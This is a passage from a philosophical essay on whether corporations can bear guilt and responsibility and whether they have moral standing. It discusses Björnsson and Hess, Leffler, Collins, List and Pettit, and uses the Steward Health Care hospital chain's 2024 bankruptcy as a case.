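Björnsson and Hess illustrate the idea with their own fictional company, Acme. A rival, B-Corp, accuses Acme of polluting a river, and a quick investigation seems to confirm it. Acme's board votes to accept responsibility. The company reprimands the managers who designed the production line, gives money to environmental causes and prepares to clean up the river. A more thorough investigation then shows that B-Corp was the polluter and had tried to shift the blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how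 to retaliate. Björnsson and Hess regard this response as the corporate equivalent of indignation.

As with Acme's other commitments, its employees don't have to privately agree that the company did anything wrong. Some may become more careful about chemicals without anyone telling them to. If their managers tolerate or reward this care, it can become a lasting habit of the company.

The last feature in the table is the hardest to establish. A hospital could apologise because its lawyers have worked out that families who get an apology are less likely to sue. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company may adopt a policy of taking responsibility partly to protect its image, but later act on it simply because the company has done harm. Human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, but we don't conclude that people who feel guilty are calculating the benefits.

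We could test the hospital's motives by comparing cases. If it writes to every family it has harmed, including those who don't know that anything went wrong, the harm seems to trigger the apology. If it writes only when a lawsuit looks likely, the apology is a legal tactic. According to *corporate moral credit*, though, a company can deserve credit for an action even if it also cares about profit. *Corporate Sincerity* proposes that a company's statement is sincere if it is meant to express certain values and those values guide the company. On that account, the hospital's letter could be sincere even if the chief executive felt nothing as she signed it, but not if the hospital went on using untested pumps, however upset she was.

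Guilt also directs attention. The philosopher Paul Russell compares someone who lacks moral emotions to someone who can't feel fear. Someone without fear may know that a cliff is dangerous, but because she doesn't feel the danger, she may forget about it when she is busy. A hospital that had only a written rule about testing pumps might forget it in the same way during a busy winter. Björnsson and Hess think a company can solve this problem by giving authority to people who are good at noticing moral risks, and by using promotions, penalties and training. A safety officer with the power to stop a purchase could keep the hospital's attention on the risk even if everyone else had lost interest.

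They argue that if corporations can have their own beliefs and wants, they can also have equivalents of guilt and indignation. They acknowledge that some readers will find corporate guilt so implausible that they will instead deny that corporations have beliefs and wants. They don't claim that every company has these capacities. Some companies lack the offices and habits needed for them, but public anger can push a company to create these, so blaming a hospital that can't yet respond properly may help it become able to.

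### Guilt without feeling

The obvious objection is that guilt is a feeling. If only the hospital's staff feel bad about the patient's death, the hospital itself has no guilt, however good its complaints procedure is. Björnsson and Hess answer that they don't need to settle what guilt is, because they are asking what a moral agent must be able to do. They see no reason why the unpleasant feeling should be necessary if something else can motivate the hospital and keep its attention on what it did.

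People may, though, want a wrongdoer to feel pain over the wrong. Someone who compensates her victims cheerfully and sleeps well seems not to grasp the seriousness of what she did. Björnsson and Hess don't think that pain is essential, but they suggest a substitute. A company that accepts that its values were wrong has to change the commitments and habits that depended on them. This causes disruptive internal conflict, which the company has reason to avoid.

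The substitute isn't very convincing, because moving to a new computer system also throws a hospital into conflict it would rather avoid, and nobody would think the hospital had suffered for its wrongs. If the daughter wants safer pumps and compensation, an unfeeling hospital can give her both. But if she wants somebody to understand what losing her father was like, she needs a person, such as the nurse who was with him or a director who has lost a parent. A hospital that sends someone to sit with her, not just a letter, can at least give her that person's sympathy.

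Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility requires feeling. Neil Levy holds that a responsible agent needs only access consciousness, not feeling. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, argues against him on ethical, epistemic and neuroscientific grounds. If Levy is right, a hospital's lack of feeling does not excuse it. Otherwise, we may have to blame only its staff, even when the fault came from a procedure that none of them designed.

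Stephanie Collins (2022), in *I, Volkswagen*, tries to avoid that choice. She observes that philosophers who defend collective blame usually compare organisations to complicated robots, but we don't blame robots. She thinks this is because blame requires a capacity for "moral self-awareness", which robots lack. On her account, an organisation can have this capacity because people are parts of it, and under certain conditions one member's awareness can be the organisation's awareness of itself. In *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023), Collins goes further and argues that an organisation can literally feel guilt when its members feel guilty as members.

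Suppose the hospital's medical director reads the inquiry's report and thinks, with horror, "We did this." She did nothing wrong herself and wasn't at the hospital when it bought the pumps. Her guilt makes sense only as guilt about what the hospital did, and the hospital acts on it, because she has the authority to change how it buys equipment. Her guilt is a more natural candidate for the hospital's guilt than a board vote, and it includes a real feeling.

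But the guilt a director feels is still her own. If the medical director is ashamed and the finance director is annoyed about the cost of compensation, we have to decide whether the hospital feels shame, annoyance or both. And if the medical director's distress is also the hospital's, either they share one experience or there is a second in addition to hers. Nothing she does or says gives us a reason to suppose there is a second. If there is only one, we have already counted it as hers, so the hospital's guilt adds no further suffering.

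### Leffler's zombie agents

The philosopher Olof Leffler (2023), in *Zombies Incorporated*, thinks that corporations only imitate real agents, and he compares them to Chalmers's unfeeling zombies. In his view, a state is mental only if its owner could experience it, even if she isn't experiencing it now. He goes further than List and concludes that corporations have no mental states, because they can't experience anything. What we call their beliefs and wants only play the same role as real ones.

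He reaches this view partly through an argument about how we may treat corporations. He calls an agent with the same type of psychology as a human being a "standard agent". The argument goes as follows:

1. We owe any standard agent an important type of moral concern.
2. We don't owe corporations that type of concern.
3. So corporations are not standard agents.

Leffler supports the second premise with three examples. First, people have a right to vote and to join a political party, but it would be wrong to give a corporation these rights. Second, he imagines a president who must settle a wage dispute between workers, who want to spend more on their own lives, and companies, which want to invest more. Either decision would increase the total satisfaction of wants by the same amount and have no other important effects. Leffler thinks the president should obviously favour the workers. Third,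 it would be monstrous to kill someone for driving a very polluting car and denying climate change, but it may be reasonable to shut down a coal company that causes the same damage and spreads the same falsehoods.

The voting example is weak evidence about the moral standing of corporations. A hospital chain can register a new company in a day, so if companies could vote, its owners could create as many votes as they liked. We would have to refuse companies the vote for that reason even if each of them could feel pain.

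The wage dispute is a better test, but favouring the workers does not show that the companies' wants count for nothing. The president should favour the workers even if the companies' wants count only slightly less than the workers'. To test whether the companies' wants count at all, suppose that the companies stood to gain a thousand times as much satisfaction as the workers, still with no effect on shareholders, customers or anybody else. Someone who would still choose the workers must think that a company's wants count for less than a thousandth as much as a person's. Many people would probably choose the workers at any ratio, though it is hard to imagine a company investing so much money without affecting anyone.

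Leffler's argument also depends on trusting widely shared moral intuitions over theories of agency. He compares this with trusting a perception because many people have had it. But people have often shared mistaken intuitions about whose interests count, and they may judge a very unfamiliar being's interests as poorly as its feelings. Kenneth Silver, whose 2019 article Leffler discusses, suggests that corporations resemble us in their complex psychology but differ from us so much in other ways that we may be biased against them. Since a mistake could be serious, he thinks we should stay open to the possibility that corporations have experiences.

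Leffler replies that a mistake in the other direction would be serious too, because corporations with the moral standing of people could do a lot of damage to people, animals and the planet. He adds that a rock is very different from us, and we take this as a reason to think that it has no experiences, not as a sign of our prejudice. The comparison is not quite fair, since a rock, unlike a corporation, doesn't process information or pursue goals. But we would need some positive reason to think that a hospital chain feels anything, and our inability to imagine its feelings doesn't provide one.

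### Whether an organisation's wants count

Even if a hospital chain feels nothing, things can go well or badly for it in some sense. This is different from having moral standing, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. Running a car without oil is bad for the car, but nobody wrongs the car by doing it.

One argument for giving organisations moral standing relies on the desire-satisfaction theory of well-being. According to this theory, a life goes well for someone to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she ever learns that she got it. The argument then runs:

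1. An agent benefits when the world comes to match its wants, and suffers harm when it doesn't.
2. A hospital chain has wants of its own.
3. So we can benefit or harm a hospital chain.
4. If we can benefit or harm something, we have some moral reason to consider it.

The argument can explain cases that involve no feeling. If someone secretly breaks a promise to a dying patient, many of us think he wrongs her even though she never finds out. So the harm doesn't seem to consist in how she feels about it.

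But if wants are only functional states, the argument applies to too many things. A thermostat may have a want in List's very thin sense, and we don't owe it a warm room. We could require more complicated wants, but it is hard to see why complexity alone should turn a target into a moral claim. Agents can also be multiplied, which raises a problem much like the one about votes. If the invented chain split into twelve companies, each with its own margin target, there would be twelve agents with wants instead of one. It would be strange if that legal change made the chain's profits more morally important.

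People who hold that only feeling beings have moral standing avoid these results without having to say that every harm is an unpleasant experience. A patient under general anaesthetic may feel nothing for two hours, but a surgeon who operated on her for practice would still wrong her. On this view, that is because she has the capacity to feel and it makes a difference to her how her life goes. The dying patient had this capacity too, but as far as we know, a hospital chain never has it.

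This view still has to explain why we should care about things that can't feel. Leffler's candidates include ecosystems, the world's oldest tree and the pyramids, and he handles them by distinguishing two kinds of moral standing. Something is "respectable" if its standing limits what we may do to it in pursuit of our own interests. Something is "notable" if we ought to take account of it, but our own interests determine how. For example, we may destroy a notable thing and put a model of it in a museum. He thinks that corporations are notable at best, and suggests IKEA as a possible example, comparing it to the pyramids.

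Notability may not be a form of moral standing. If human interests entirely determine how we treat something, we seem to be giving moral consideration to people, not to the thing. Leffler is open to this objection and says that, without the distinction, corporations plausibly have no moral standing.

Leffler nevertheless thinks we have good reasons to treat corporations as though they had more standing than they do. He compares this to telling a small child off for eating a sweet that she couldn't really resist. We know she isn't fully responsible, but treating her as responsible helps her become so. He calls this "bluffing". If patients and newspapers blame a hospital for its pumps, its managers gain an incentive to set up a safety office. If people pay the hospital's bills on time and expect fairness in return, it may become fairer. When something serious is at stake, though, he thinks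 we should stop bluffing and put people's interests before the corporation's.

Silver thinks that anyone who accepts corporate agency should accept that corporations matter morally, though perhaps not in the way that people do. Leffler reports Silver's view that a corporation may care less about life and freedom than about keeping its assets secure and being able to pay shareholders, so the rights that suit it may differ from ours. Leffler answers that we may treat corporations worse than people, not only differently. Silver's proposal could still work for some small duties. If a hospital chain has an interest in keeping its property safe, we might owe it to the chain not to steal its equipment, though we already have enough reason not to, because patients need it.

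Adam Lovett and Stefan Riedener defend a position between these two. Like Leffler, they think organisations have a fragmented moral standing, meaning that we owe them some things but much less than we owe people. They trace this standing to the value of group agency for human beings. People acting through an organisation can do more complex and sophisticated things than they could alone, and Lovett and Riedener consider this an excellent kind of agency, valuable in itself.

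Leffler objects that complexity isn't always good. A hospital that needs six signatures to order a bandage acts in a more complex way than a nurse who takes one from a drawer, but it doesn't act better. Lovett and Riedener's suggestion is more plausible for achievements people can be proud of, such as a transplant programme that depends on the skill and trust of hundreds of staff. But then the value might lie in what the staff have achieved together, and it wouldn't follow that we owe anything to the hospital itself.

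### Responsibility without equal rights

List and Pettit hold that organisations should bear responsibility for what they do but shouldn't have the same rights as people. An oil company should answer for its spills, and society should keep it under especially strict control. An organisation should have only those rights that serve individual people, or perhaps individual animals. A hospital chain, for example, should have the right to make contracts, because without it the chain couldn't hire nurses or buy medicine, and patients would suffer.

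In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the US Supreme Court ruled that some of the constitution's free-speech protections apply to corporations as well as to people. Citizens United, a conservative lobby group, had wanted to broadcast and advertise a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 presidential campaign. List and Pettit's view implies that we should ask whether protecting corporations' speech serves individuals, for instance by letting members of a group speak together or by giving voters more information. If a hospital chain's advertisements against a limit on hospital prices mostly drown out patients' voices, then on their view the chain has no further claim to be heard for its own sake.

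Critics asked how List and Pettit could justify giving a person rights for her own sake but a company rights only for other people's sake, if both are agents in the same functional sense. List later replied that the difference could be consciousness. An agent may need a capacity for felt experience to matter morally for its own sake, and organisations have little or none. On this view, responsibility doesn't require that capacity, so an organisation can be to blame even if it can't be a victim.

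Björnsson and Hess also deny that a moral agent automatically matters for its own sake, although they don't argue the point at length. On their view, a hospital chain could be responsible for its actions even if nobody could wrong it. The reverse is familiar from newborn babies, whom we can wrong although they can't be to blame for anything.

This position depends on organisations having little or no experience. If a theory of consciousness implied that hospital chains have substantial experience, List's reply would count in their favour, and we would have to ask whether closing one was cruel. For now, List can give a clear reason for unequal rights without denying that the chain is an agent.

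### What disappeared with Steward

Steward Health Care, a for-profit American chain, had 31 hospitals when it filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. It then sold or closed them. Two in Massachusetts, Carney Hospital in Boston and Nashoba Valley Medical Center in Ayer, closed at the end of August 2024. Many people can lose something when a chain breaks up this way.

| Who may lose | What they may lose |
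|---|---|
| Patients | A nearby emergency department, a doctor who knows them, and sometimes their health or life |
| Staff | Jobs, seniority and colleagues |
| Suppliers, lenders and landlords | Money that the chain owes them |
| Owners | Whatever their shares were worth |
| Neighbouring hospitals | Spare beds and time, as displaced patients arrive |
| Towns | An employer, tax revenue and a place with shared memories |

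Some people may gain. A rival may get more patients who bring in money, and a town may be better off if a competent owner takes over a neglected hospital. The table also doesn't measure how bad each loss is. An extra twenty minutes in an ambulance is far worse for a patient having a heart attack than lost interest is for a lender.

To find out whether the chain itself loses anything, we can imagine a case in which nobody else does. Suppose an equally good operator buys every hospital. The staff keep their jobs and colleagues, the patients notice only a new sign, the creditors get all their money, and the owners receive a fair price. Only the chain ends, along with its targets, plans and way of making decisions.

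On the desire-satisfaction view, something bad has still happened, because nobody will carry out the chain's plans for next year. If the chain wanted to survive as an end in itself, the sale also frustrated that want permanently. Someone who holds that only feeling beings can matter will see no loss, and neither will List and Pettit, because no individual is worse off. Lovett and Riedener could say that a valuable form of human cooperation has ended, though its value would depend on how well the chain had worked. Leffler might allow some remembrance of the chain, such as keeping a few photographs.

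The feeling-based answer seems right here, because it is hard to name anything we should regret on the chain's behalf once everybody else is fine. The chain's unfinished plans were to treat patients and earn money, and the new operator can do both.

The end of a hospital chain may seem to matter in itself because a real liquidation also brings so many losses to people. A nurse who worked at Carney for thirty years may grieve for the hospital itself and not only for her job. Her grief is real and is a reason to treat the closure with some ceremony, but we would do so for her sake rather than the hospital's.

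It is also unclear when a chain ends. A bankrupt company can still exist in law after its last hospital has gone, while a few people collect debts and pay creditors. By then, no forecast or target guides any patient's care, so the group agent that ran the hospitals may have ended long before the legal person does. And if the directors of a healthy chain voted to merge it into a better one because this served the chain's own aims, there would be little to regret about its end, even on the desire-satisfaction view.
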